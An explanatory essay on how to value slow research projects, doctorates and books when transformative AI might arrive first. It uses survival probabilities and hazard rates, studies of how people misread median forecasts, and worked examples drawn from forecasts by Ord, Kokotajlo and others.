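# Valuing long-running projects whose payoff arrives after a forecast date

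## Projects that outlast a forecast, and the terms needed to value them

Some research and development takes decades to pay off. A new reproductive technology or a young scientific field may need years of work before anyone benefits. People planning such work often face a forecast of a large event that could end, change or overtake the benefit. Writers have discussed this problem in most detail in the debate on artificial intelligence, where the event is usually the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Plant breeders have the same problem when the disease they are working against may evolve before they finish, and so do the builders of a slow spacecraft that a faster one may pass on the way.

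The usual objection to a long project in this position is that the event will come in about ten years and the project needs twenty, so the project is worthless. People have raised this objection against very different kinds of work.

Human reproductive genetics takes especially long to pay off. Its advocates want parents to be able to select or edit the genomes of their future children. Some hope that a generation with many more first-rate minds would find a way to keep advanced AI under control, a problem they think is too hard for today's researchers. Even once the technique works, the children need nearly twenty years to grow up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* wrote that simple genetics "seems obviously too slow". A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, another post on human enhancement, accepted that cognitive enhancement could help if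 it reached a large scale before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work). But the commenter expected little from the available methods by then, and thought enhanced humans could keep pace with AGI for at most a few weeks or months after it arrived.

A doctorate is much quicker, but the business press has carried the same objection to it. In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore (2026) quotes Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and holds a doctorate in AI: "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD." Tarifi extended the warning to degrees in medicine and law. David Bessis, in *Letter to a PhD student*, quotes a message from someone at the end of a doctorate who had read that AGI was one to three years away and asked whether all the current research was "all for naught".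 The thesis will be ready in time, but the student doubts that its results will be useful in the years afterwards, as they were supposed to be.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes how he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He wrote it anyway, and it reached an audience. For a while afterwards, he believed there was no time for another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, win a contract, write it and publish it, and then a year or more for it to gain enough influence. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the argument that time was too short. Some people apply the same reasoning to careers in general and advise working only on projects that pay off within a year or two. Ord rejects this as a blanket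 rule in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

### The arrival date and its probabilities

Each of these arguments depends on the arrival date, the unknown date on which the forecast event happens. That event needs a clear definition. In their tutorial for cancer researchers, *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) advise analysts to state which event they mean and when observation starts and ends. They also prefer an event that nobody can misclassify, such as death from any cause rather than death from one disease.

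Transformative AI has no such clear starting point. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares forecasters to hikers who climb through a cloud and later agree that they were inside it, but can't name the moment they entered. He still finds the idea good enough for planning, and he sets his threshold at the point where plans would start to go wrong. His examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He thinks work that matures after that point would probably suffer serious disruption.

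The terms for uncertain dates come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long something takes to happen. Medical researchers use it for the time from diagnosis to relapse or death, and *Entropy in the Assessment of the Labour Market Situation* applies its functions to the labour market.

The probability density, f(t), describes how a forecaster spreads belief over the possible dates. It is high around dates that seem likely and low around dates that seem unlikely, and the area under it between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. The cumulative probability, F(t), is the area from now up to time t, or in other words the probability that the event has happened by then. The survival probability is what remains:

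S(t) = 1 − F(t)

The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. In Clark and colleagues' example of 825 women with ovarian cancer, five-year survival was 29%, so the probability of death within five years was 71%.

At the median arrival date, F(t) and S(t) both equal 0.5, so the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened by then. The same tutorial describes a lung cancer trial in which the 86 patients on radiotherapy alone had a median of 232 days before relapse, and 16 of them had no recorded relapse. The tail of a forecast is the stretch well beyond the median. Survival times typically include many early events and a few very late ones, which pull the mean upwards. Clark and colleagues note that because of this skew, researchers do not often use the mean.

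The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. It differs from the density because of that last condition. Formally it is the density divided by the survival probability:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Strictly speaking, the hazard is a rate per unit of time and not a probability, as *Do Insect Populations Die at Constant Rates as They Become Older?* points out, but at a few per cent a year the two figures hardly differ. The hazard at every date determines the survival curve, and vice versa.

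Hazards can follow different patterns over time. Clark and colleagues sketch a constant hazard for healthy people, a rising one for leukaemia patients, a falling one for patients recovering from surgery, and one that rises and then falls for people with tuberculosis. Medical statisticians can estimate these curves from patient data. There are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count, so a survival curve for it shows how likely one forecaster thinks each arrival date is, and two careful forecasters may draw very different curves.

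### An example: a 5% chance every year

tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, a blog post on long-term plans to prevent an AI catastrophe, uses about the simplest forecast there is. Whatever the year, if the catastrophe has not come yet, there is a 5% chance that it comes within the next twelve months. The post describes this as a fairly aggressive forecast, meaning an early one.

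The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.95. For two years it is 0.95 × 0.95, and for t years

S(t) = 0.95^t

The median is the time at which 0.95^t falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. The yearly chance is equivalent to a continuous rate of −ln 0.95, or about 0.0513. The mean is 1 divided by that rate, or about 19.5 years. The density is 0.0513 × 0.95^t, which tsvibt rounds to 0.05 × 0.95^t.

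| Years from now | Event has happened, F(t) | No event yet, S(t) | Chance, seen from today, that it comes in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 79% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 87% | 13% | 0.6% |

The last column falls even though the hazard stays at 5% throughout. Seen from today, the event is less likely to come in the forty-first year than in the first, but only because it will probably have come already. If it has not, the chance for the coming year is still 5%. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and reaches year ten with no event therefore has a median 13.5 years away, the same as at the start, rather than 3.5. Seen from today, there is a 13% chance that the event will not have happened by year 40, almost three times the original median.

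A flat hazard is mainly a teaching device whose advantage is that anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. An AI forecaster may have reasons to expect the hazard to rise for some years and then fall. One reason, from Ord's conversation with Wiblin, is that AGI may need more than improved algorithms if ever larger systems have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s.

### What the event does to the payoff

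The discussion so far concerns only the date of the event. How the event would affect the project is a separate question, and people who call a late project worthless may mean quite different things.

The forecast event may end a project's payoff. In tsvibt's model, the event is AI destroying the world, and a plan to prevent it achieves nothing if it finishes a year late. Even if civilisation comes through the event well, a book that urges people to prepare for transformative AI has to have most of its effect before the arrival date.

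A project can also become obsolete because something else supplies its payoff, even though the project could still succeed. In the article by Fore, Tarifi expects that even problems such as applying AI to robotics will be solved before a new student finishes, so the years of study would produce nothing that the world still lacks. The loss is smaller than it first looks, since the world gets the benefit anyway and only the duplicated effort is wasted. But this is true only if the substitute provides the same benefit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that aligned superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability that acts as people intend, could solve some of the challenges of rapid AI progress but not others. Some challenges will come before any such system exists, so a project aimed at one of those is not obsolete just because very capable AI is on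 its way.

Finally, the event may change how much a project matters, and the size of that change can depend on when the event arrives. Leverage is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if the event arrives at a given date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares a world in which AI research becomes fully automatic around 2027 with one in which this happens by 2045. In the later world, people who work on AI safety have had about twenty more years to understand the problem and gather resources, although a crowded field may leave them few good ways to spend money. The same research could therefore matter more in one world than in the other. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that safety and governance probably get less attention now than they will later, which raises the value of direct work today, apart from any risk that slower work comes too late.

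Arguments about reproductive genetics often fail to separate these effects. If AI destroys the world while the children are still at school, the payoff ends. If safe AI arrives and solves the control problem without them, the part of the project meant to help solve it is obsolete, though any gain in the children's health would remain. If AI comes late, they may be of working age when good researchers can do the most. Anyone who objects that the project is too slow should say which of these outcomes they mean, because the value of a project that misses the forecast date is different in each.

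### The inputs to a valuation

Every valuation of a long project needs three inputs: when the project delivers, when the forecast event may happen, and what the work is worth before and after the event.

Delivery starts at the completion time, which is uncertain. tsvibt gives the plan a probability density over the number of years it might take, instead of a single finishing date. Projects also differ in how they deliver. A plan to prevent a catastrophe may do all its good at the moment it is ready. A doctorate can yield papers along the way and then a career, so a late event cuts off only part of the benefit.

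The valuation requires the survival probability, meaning the chance that the event has not yet happened, at each date when the project might deliver. The median is only one point on that curve. The valuation also depends on whether the date of the event and the date of delivery are connected. tsvibt assumes that the arrival of the catastrophe is independent of how the plan works out, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The assumption would fail if, for example, AI tools sped up the laboratory work in the same futures in which dangerous AI came early, or if the project itself led people to slow AI down.

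The last input covers what the work achieves if it is ready before the event, which may vary with leverage, and its residual value if it is not. The residual value is what the work is still worth if the event comes before completion. It may be anything from nothing to a considerable amount, and someone has to estimate it for each project.

The usual objection uses a single number for each input: twenty years, ten years and zero. Even if the zero is right, the other two numbers do not determine how likely the project is to finish before the event. With a constant hazard and a median of ten years, there is a 25% chance that the event has not happened by year twenty. A forecaster who was almost certain that the event would fall between years eight and twelve could give the same median, but would see almost no chance of reaching year twenty without it.

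## What a median arrival date says, and why it is read as a deadline

Half of the probability in a forecast lies after the median, and that half may all fall within two years of the median or be spread over the rest of the century.

In a symmetrical forecast with a single peak, the median, the mean and the most likely date (the mode) are the same. Forecasts of an arrival date are seldom symmetrical, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can arrive almost indefinitely late. A forecaster who is quite unsure will therefore put a lot of probability on early dates and spread the rest thinly over late ones. In a right-skewed forecast like this, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean. With the flat 5% hazard of the earlier example, the most likely single year is the next one, the median is 13.5 years away and the mean is 19.5. A forecaster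 asked for a single date could honestly give any of these three.

The mode is the best choice for someone who can bet on only one year, and the median is the date at which an even bet on "before or after" is fair. Neither date gives the planner of a long project the probability that the forecast event will still not have happened when the project is finished.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo is a good example because he is known for expecting AI early and publishes his full probability distribution. He forecasts when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord reports Kokotajlo's distribution as of 2026. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030. He gives a 10% chance that it will arrive within a year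 and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. The first column of figures below is his, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Presidential term | Chance that the event falls in this term | Chance that it falls in this term if it has not come earlier | Chance of no event by the end of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 72% |
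| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 37% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 24% |
| All later terms | 24% | | |

Suppose the event has not happened by January 2033 and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else that changes his mind. Of the 37% probability he had assigned to later dates, 24 points fall after January 2037. His new median would therefore be more than four years away, even though his old one passed about three years earlier.

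The mean is later still. Even if every arrival came on the earliest date these figures allow, the average wait from the start of 2026 would be about six years, compared with four years for the median. The real mean must be higher because a few very late dates pull it up.

Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five years". Kokotajlo gives the event a 35% chance of arriving in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, which contains that whole window. A planner who relies on the window therefore has at least a 65% chance of being wrong, by Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord suggests telling policymakers that the event could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

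### Gould's eight months

Cancer patients meet the same problem when a doctor quotes a median survival time. The best-known account is Gould (1985), *The Median Isn't the Message*, an essay that the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote for *Discover* about his own illness (reprinted in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, 2013). In July 1982, Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually associated with asbestos. He read in the medical literature that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery. He suspected that most people without statistical training would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months".

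After about fifteen minutes of shock, he began to reason about the curve. Half of the patients lived longer than eight months. He was young, his disease had been found fairly early and he would get excellent treatment, so he had reason to expect to be in that half. He also reasoned that the distribution had to be right-skewed, because the half who died earlier had to fall between zero and eight months, while the other half could spread over many years. The published data showed a small tail lasting several years. The figures also described patients on conventional treatment, and he was about to start an experimental one. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, he lived for another twenty years and died of a different cancer at 60.

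Gould's survival proves little on its own, since a patient who died in the seventh month could not have written the essay. His reasoning about the curve is sound, but one part does not carry over to AI. The hospital figures covered patients in general, and Gould knew favourable things about himself that they left out. A forecaster's distribution for AI is supposed to include everything the forecaster already knows, so a planner who accepts it cannot assume that the event will come in the late half. In Forethought's essay, Ord fears that government ministers who hear that the range is wide will pick the date they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

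### How people understand medians and uncertain forecasts

Gould only suspected that untrained readers misunderstand a median, but Lobb, Butow and colleagues tested this in *Communicating prognosis in early breast cancer* (1999), with 100 Australian women recently diagnosed with the disease. Their questionnaire described a fictional patient whose doctor tells her that the median time for her cancer to return without further treatment is about five years. Only 27% chose the right meaning, that half of the women with a cancer like hers will have it return within five years. Another 43% thought five years was the average, and 20% did not understand the word "median".

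The remaining 10% must have chosen the only other answer, that if a woman's cancer comes back, it will do so within five years, although the paper's summary words their answer differently. This answer treats the median as a deadline, and it was the least popular. Most of the women who answered wrongly had confused the median with the mean. The same women did far better with a plain probability, and 86% correctly understood a statement of the absolute risk of relapse.

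Davey, Butow and Armstrong (2003), in *Cancer patients' preferences for written prognostic information provided outside the clinical context*, interviewed 26 patients and found the same confusion with the average. They also showed them survival graphs that stopped at an arbitrary year. The sample was small, but six of the 26 took the end of the graph to be the longest that anyone could live. One said, "all of a sudden you're off the scale".

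In *Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients*, Clarke, Kennedy and MacDonagh (2008) asked 120 outpatients in south-west England five questions about a 75-year-old with a predicted life expectancy of ten years, which is a mean and not a median. One question was whether this person had an equal chance of being dead or alive in ten years. Only 30% answered all five correctly. Some patients wanted to know their own chance of survival but not their life expectancy. The researchers say the reason is unclear, but suggest that these patients may have understood life expectancy as a definitive end point. When patients were told that someone had a 70% chance of being alive in ten years, only 20% answered all five questions correctly. Quoting probabilities instead of averages may help, as it did in Sydney, but it does not guarantee that people will understand the forecast.

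Reading a median as a deadline is an example of a more general mistake, which the psychologists Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call the deterministic construal error. People make this error when they mistake a display of uncertainty for a single definite quantity. The researchers discovered it by accident after drawing a bracket to show the range in which a temperature would fall with 80% probability, with the best forecast in the middle and a clear key beside it. Some participants gave the top of the bracket as the most likely daytime high and the bottom as the most likely night-time low. In all, 36% thought the bracket showed the temperature's rise and fall over a day.

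The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the picture and an extra line that showed the real daily rise and fall. People kept making the mistake at about the same rate. When the researchers replaced the picture with a forecast in words and numbers, 94% identified the high and low temperatures correctly.

Experts make the error too. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters read stronger colours on a map of rain probability as heavier rain. They argue that one outcome is easier to think about than many with different likelihoods, so people settle on one before they notice they had a choice. They add that this shortcut is somewhat practical, since most decisions come down to acting or not acting.

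These experiments support the idea that people drop uncertainty when they can, but they mostly concern pictures, and AI forecasts usually reach the public as a single year with no range. Joslyn and Savelli studied a closer case, single-number weather forecasts, and found the opposite. People who saw only one predicted temperature still expected the actual temperature to differ, and they expected larger errors for days further ahead. They even allowed for a wider range than people who had seen the interval. They probably learned this from years of wrong weather forecasts. Nobody has comparable experience with forecasts of transformative AI, so it is hard to say whether the public makes the same allowance there.

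Some cancer specialists now avoid quoting a median alone. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* recommends giving three ranges: a worst case for the shortest-lived tenth of patients, a typical case for the middle half and a best case for the longest-lived tenth. In a correction to their paper on the method, Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2024) give an example with a median of 12 months, where the worst case is less than 3 months, the typical case is 6 to 24 months and the best case is 36 months or longer. A review, *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, describes a study in which patients judged three scenarios more helpful than a median for understanding their prognosis and planning. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a test of their understanding.

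The format would suit AI forecasts, but with different multiples. In the cancer example, the best case starts at three times the median. The latest tenth of Kokotajlo's forecast distribution starts more than 25 years away, over six times his median of four years.

### The reception of AI 2027

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI very quickly takes over AI research. His median was 2027 when the writing began, but had moved to 2028 by the launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by a member of the team, openly acknowledged the change and explained that the scenario stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying.

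According to Ord, many media outlets nevertheless reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. When the authors later published a new model with new dates, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Irish Examiner* ran the same headline without the word "Leading". The word "delays" implies a schedule, but no one had set one. The article under the headline was more careful, mentioning that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date.

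In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objects that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and others implied that it had been confident of reaching a milestone such as AGI in 2027. The group says it never was, and it has added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword to make this clearer. It also objects to comparisons between its old modal date and the median from its new model. Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast has a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030, so a newspaper that printed the mode one month and the median the next would report a two-year delay even though he had not changed his mind.

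The newspapers were right about the direction, since Ord also says that Kokotajlo's timelines have lengthened a little. The authors share some of the blame because they used a year as the title, and far more people see a title than read a footnote about modes and medians.

Ord expects some people to write off the whole field if 2027 passes without incident, because most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports experiments suggesting that he is right about how people judge a forecast afterwards. 180 Norwegian students received two experts' forecasts of how much a lake would rise. One expert said most likely 40 centimetres, and the other said most likely 20 to 60. The students then learned how far the water had risen. They gave the expert with the single number a lower rating for every extra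 ten centimetres, but rated the expert with the range about equally correct at 40, 50 and 60 centimetres and lower only at 70.

People can also misjudge forecasts given as ranges. In another experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 kilometres, and a second gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 kilometres. The two forecasts are compatible, and half of all floods should fall outside a 50% range. But when the flood fell outside the narrow range and within the wide one, participants rated the first geologist's correctness at an average of 3.17 out of 7 and the second's at 6.06.

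Wording helped more. Participants judged a statement that the water "can" rise by 60 centimetres to be reasonably correct even when it rose by 70. This suggests that if 2027 passed without the predicted advance, readers would find "AI could do this as early as 2027" more accurate than a title that seems to give a fixed date.

### When the event may never happen

Some forecasters give a median only for the case in which the event happens at all. This conditional median is always earlier than the overall one if there is a real chance that the event never comes. Write p for the probability that it ever comes, and G(t) for the probability that it has come by time t, given that it comes at some point. Then

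F(t) = p × G(t)

and the overall median is the time at which G(t) reaches 0.5 / p. The table applies this to the flat 5% hazard, now taken as the forecast for the case in which the event does come.

| Chance that the event ever comes | Median if it comes | Overall median | No event by year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 years | 13.5 years | 13% |
| 80% | 13.5 years | 19.1 years | 30% |
| 60% | 13.5 years | 34.9 years | 48% |
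| 40% | 13.5 years | none | 65% |

If an event has only a 40% chance of ever happening, it has no overall median arrival date, because the probability that it has happened never reaches 50%. The conditional median, which counts only the cases where the event happens, still looks like an ordinary date. The overall mean is not finite either, because it includes the cases where the event never happens.

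In one question of the breast cancer questionnaire, 30% of women like the fictional patient will relapse within five years. If few of the others relapse later, fewer than half will ever relapse, so the group as a whole has no median time to relapse, although the women who do relapse have one. Someone valuing a long project needs a survival probability that includes the cases where the forecast event never happens. Before using a published median, they should check whether the forecaster left those cases out.

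### Current forecasts side by side

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The individual forecasts that Ord collected in the Forethought essay still differ widely, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (early 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly" no later than 2030, for a closely related milestone |
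| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2026) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | 80% between 2027 and some date after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI that learns any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a human | Median 2032 | A broad, right-skewed curve |
| Toby Ord (2026) | AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 | 80% between 3 and 100 years away |
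| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | None quoted with this median |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | None quoted | 80% range runs from years to centuries |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians are fifteen years apart partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events. A planner should start with the event that would damage the project. A novelist may have little to fear from the automation of remote work, while a company that trains remote workers could lose its market before any of the other events in the table occur. People also disagree about how broad such forecasts should be.

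### Where the deadline reading is right

Some projects stop being useful on a known date. A policy proposal written for the present US administration loses its audience in January 2029, whether or not AI has arrived by then, so a good chance that AI will arrive later adds nothing to the proposal's value.

More often there is a real cut-off, but nobody knows when it will come. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which people had to decide when to be at a bus stop. Those who saw how likely the different arrival times were made better decisions than those who saw a single predicted time. In one version of the forecast, the bus was due in nine minutes, with roughly an 85% chance that it would come seven minutes from now or later. Someone who badly needs that bus should be at the stop in less than nine minutes, because the bus could come early.

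A plan that must be ready before dangerous AI arrives should also be finished well ahead of the median date if it can be, because by that date there is a 50% chance that it would be too late. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but he gives a 28% chance that the event he is forecasting comes before the end of January 2029. Treating 2030 as a deadline would make people too relaxed about the next two years and too quick to give up on work that finishes later.

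Treating a forecast date as a deadline does little harm when the forecast is narrow. Someone who fully accepts Amodei's statement that such AI will almost certainly come by 2030 should give a project that needs until 2035 almost no chance of finishing first. The chance depends on how late the project is compared with the spread of the forecast. Suppose a bell-shaped forecast has a median of ten years and the project delivers in year thirteen. The chance that the event has still not come by then is about 0.1% if the standard deviation is one year, and 27% if it is five years.

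## Adding up a project's value over all possible arrival dates

Suppose a project will deliver a single payoff, B, at time c, and the forecast event would wipe out that payoff if it came first. The project is worth B if the event comes after c, which has probability S(c), and nothing if it comes before. Its expected value, meaning the average over all possible arrival dates weighted by their probabilities, is therefore

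V = B × S(c)

Under the wider of the two bell-shaped forecasts above, the chance of no event by year thirteen is 27%, so a project that would deliver 100 units of benefit in that year has an expected value of 27 units.

The deadline reading multiplies the payoff by 1 for every date before the median and by 0 for every date after it, whereas the survival probability falls gradually. With a constant hazard and a median of ten years, the survival probability is 54% in year nine and 47% in year eleven. A project that slips from year nine to year eleven therefore loses 13% of its expected value, but the deadline reading would count all of it as lost. The deadline reading would also value the year-nine project at nearly twice its expected value, because it ignores the 46% chance that the event comes before year nine.

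If the completion time is uncertain, the average of S over the possible completion dates replaces S(c).

Most projects deliver their benefit over many years. Write b(t) for the benefit per year at time t. The benefit at each date arrives only if the event has not happened by then, so each year's benefit gets its own survival probability, and the value is the sum:

V = ∫ b(t) S(t) dt

Another method gives the same total. For each possible arrival date T, it multiplies everything the project delivers before T by the probability density f(T), then adds the results for all the dates. The totals match because the benefit at time t counts in every future in which the event comes later than t, and the probabilities of those futures add up to S(t). If the event may never happen, S(t) levels off above zero and the formula needs no change. The formula assumes that the benefits before the event do not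 depend on when the event comes.

### A slow project and a quick one

If the hazard is constant and the median arrival time is ten years, the probability that the event has not yet happened halves every ten years. This survival probability is S(t) = 0.5^(t/10), with t in years. In any year that begins without the event having happened, the chance that it happens that year is 6.7%.

A slow project yields nothing for 15 years and then one unit a year for 30 years. A quick project yields one unit a year from year 1 to year 6. Without the event, the slow project would deliver 30 units and the quick one 5.

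For a constant hazard, the area under the survival curve between two dates is the difference between the two survival probabilities divided by the continuous rate, which here is ln 2 / 10, or 0.0693. This gives

Slow project: (0.354 − 0.044) / 0.0693 ≈ 4.5 units

Quick project: (0.933 − 0.660) / 0.0693 ≈ 3.9 units

The deadline reading gives 0 for the slow project and 5 for the quick one. It therefore ranks the projects in the wrong order, and it overvalues the quick one because it leaves out the chance that the event comes within six years.

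Going through the arrival dates shows where the slow project's 4.5 units come from.

| When the event comes | Probability | Average units delivered by then | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 15 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Years 15 to 25 | 18% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Years 25 to 35 | 9% | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Years 35 to 45 | 4% | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| After year 45 | 4% | 30 | 1.3 |

The slow project will probably deliver nothing. More than half of its value comes from arrival dates after year 35, which have a combined probability of 9%. The quick project has a 93% chance of delivering something and a 66% chance of delivering all five units. Someone who could pay for only one project and badly needed some result might reasonably choose the quick one, even though its expected value is lower.

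The slow project's lead is also fragile. The next table keeps the hazard constant and changes only the median.

| Median arrival date | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 9 years | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 years | 11.1 | 4.4 |

Changing the median by a single year is enough to change how the projects rank. If one person puts the median at five years and another at twenty, they will value the quick project fairly similarly, but their values for the slow project will differ by a factor of twelve. Forecasts with the same median but different shapes can also give different results.

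### A constant hazard works like a discount rate

Economists often discount future benefits, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. A constant hazard has the same effect. With a median of ten years, it reduces the weight on each successive year by 6.7%. The equivalent discount rate is 7.2% in a spreadsheet that divides by one plus the rate every year (1 / 0.933 = 1.072), and 6.9% in continuous time. If the hazard changes over the years, the equivalent discount rate changes with it.

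Economists who study saving have used this idea for decades, with a person's death as the event. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) multiplies the satisfaction from consumption at each age by the probability of being alive at that age, and then by a separate factor for impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a model without an impatience factor, in which people discount future enjoyment only for the chance that they will not live to have it.

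Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. Stern saw no good reason to give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later, but he discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for the possibility that humanity would not survive. Over a century, that discount reduces the weight on a benefit by about 10%, whereas a constant hazard with a median of ten years reduces it by 99.9%.

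A project may need ordinary discounting as well as a survival probability. If D(t) is the ordinary discount factor, the formula becomes

V = ∫ b(t) S(t) D(t) dt

With constant rates in continuous time, the hazard and the discount rate add together. But the discount rate may already include the same hazard, which would then be counted twice. *A formula for success* (2020), a paper by the economics consultancy Oxera on the British government's discount rate, helps avoid this by separating three kinds of risk. Project-specific risk includes the chance that a project will be badly managed, and it belongs in the estimate of b(t). Systematic risk is the tendency of the benefits to rise and fall with the wider economy, which analysts can allow for in D(t). Catastrophic risk is the probability that society does not survive a given year because of a threat such as a meteorite.

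Suppose a funder's discount rate of 3.5% a year includes one percentage point for catastrophes. If that point is mainly for AI, adding a 6.9% hazard for AI counts part of the risk twice. The funder should remove the point, which leaves 2.5% plus 6.9%, or 9.4%. At that rate, the slow project is worth 2.4 units and the quick one 3.6. Double counting would reduce these values to 1.9 and 3.5, a loss of about a fifth for the slow project and only 3% for the quick one. If the point covers meteorites and wars unrelated to AI, the funder should keep it.

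A planner can also make this mistake when estimating the benefits. A company might count only ten years of sales for its new drug because it assumes AI will find a better one after that, and then multiply those sales by the chance that AI has not yet arrived.

Even when the funder discounts correctly, the quick project comes out ahead in this example at any rate above about 0.6% a year. The slow project therefore leads only for someone who, like Stern, gives future welfare nearly the same weight as present welfare. For a company that pays 5% on its loans, the quick project is clearly better, though the slow one still has some value.

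### Ord's book

The single-payoff formula applies to Toby Ord's reconsideration of whether to write another book. In the Forethought essay, he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Since he allows five years for a book to take effect, the book keeps S(5), or 80%, of the value he would have calculated if he had ignored AI. He admits he would have a 1 in 5 chance of "kicking myself".

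This calculation is a little generous because it puts all of the book's effect in year five. A book's influence can last for years, and Ord still meets people who work on large risks because they read *The Precipice*. His median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years after he wrote the essay, so the survival probability falls from 80% in year five to 50% in year twelve. If a new book's influence were spread evenly over those years, the book would keep roughly 65% of its value.

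The alternatives lose some value too. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so a project that pays off in three years keeps only 90%. To compare the two, let the early project deliver B at time a and the late one deliver M times as much at time c. They are equally good when M × S(c) = S(a), which gives the break-even multiplier:

M = S(a) / S(c)

When we compare Ord's book with the three-year project, M is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13, so the book is the better choice if it would do at least 13% more good.

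Under a constant hazard, the multiplier depends only on the length of the extra wait. With a median of ten years, it is 1.5 for six more years, 2.8 for fifteen and 4 for twenty. A project that takes twenty years therefore has to be four times as good as one that pays off immediately. Two similar projects are unlikely to differ that much, but the best available project can easily be four times as good as the next.

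Some people's best option would take five to ten years to pay off. Ord guesses that it would remain their best option about half the time once they took AI into account, since the best option is often several times better than the second best. His forecast implies that an option with such a wait breaks even with an immediate payoff if it is between 1.25 and about 1.7 times as valuable. On those numbers alone, an option that was several times better would nearly always stay ahead. Ord's guess is probably lower because he also counts the extra value of direct work on AI safety and governance today, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

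### A career delayed by six years

In early 2023, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, used the same kind of calculation to discuss whether people should still do doctorates. The adviser started from a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027, which gave a 9% chance that the event had already happened and a 41% chance that it would happen after January 2029, then six years away.

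The adviser assumed for the sake of argument that all work after the event would be useless. If the event has already happened, a career is worthless whether it starts now or later, so only the 91% chance that it hasn't happened matters. There is a 41% chance that it still won't have happened in six years. A six-year delay therefore leaves 41/91, or 45%, of the career's value, and the break-even multiplier is 91/41, or about 2.2. A doctorate that increased someone's later impact by more than that factor would be worth the wait, even if the forecast's median date fell before the end of the doctorate.

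The 45% is exact for a career that does all its good at one moment. It is also nearly right for a long, steady career if the hazard is constant, but in this forecast the hazard fell. The chance of no event dropped from 91% to 41% in the first six years, an average hazard of about 12% a year. It then dropped to 11% by 2050, an average hazard of about 6% a year.

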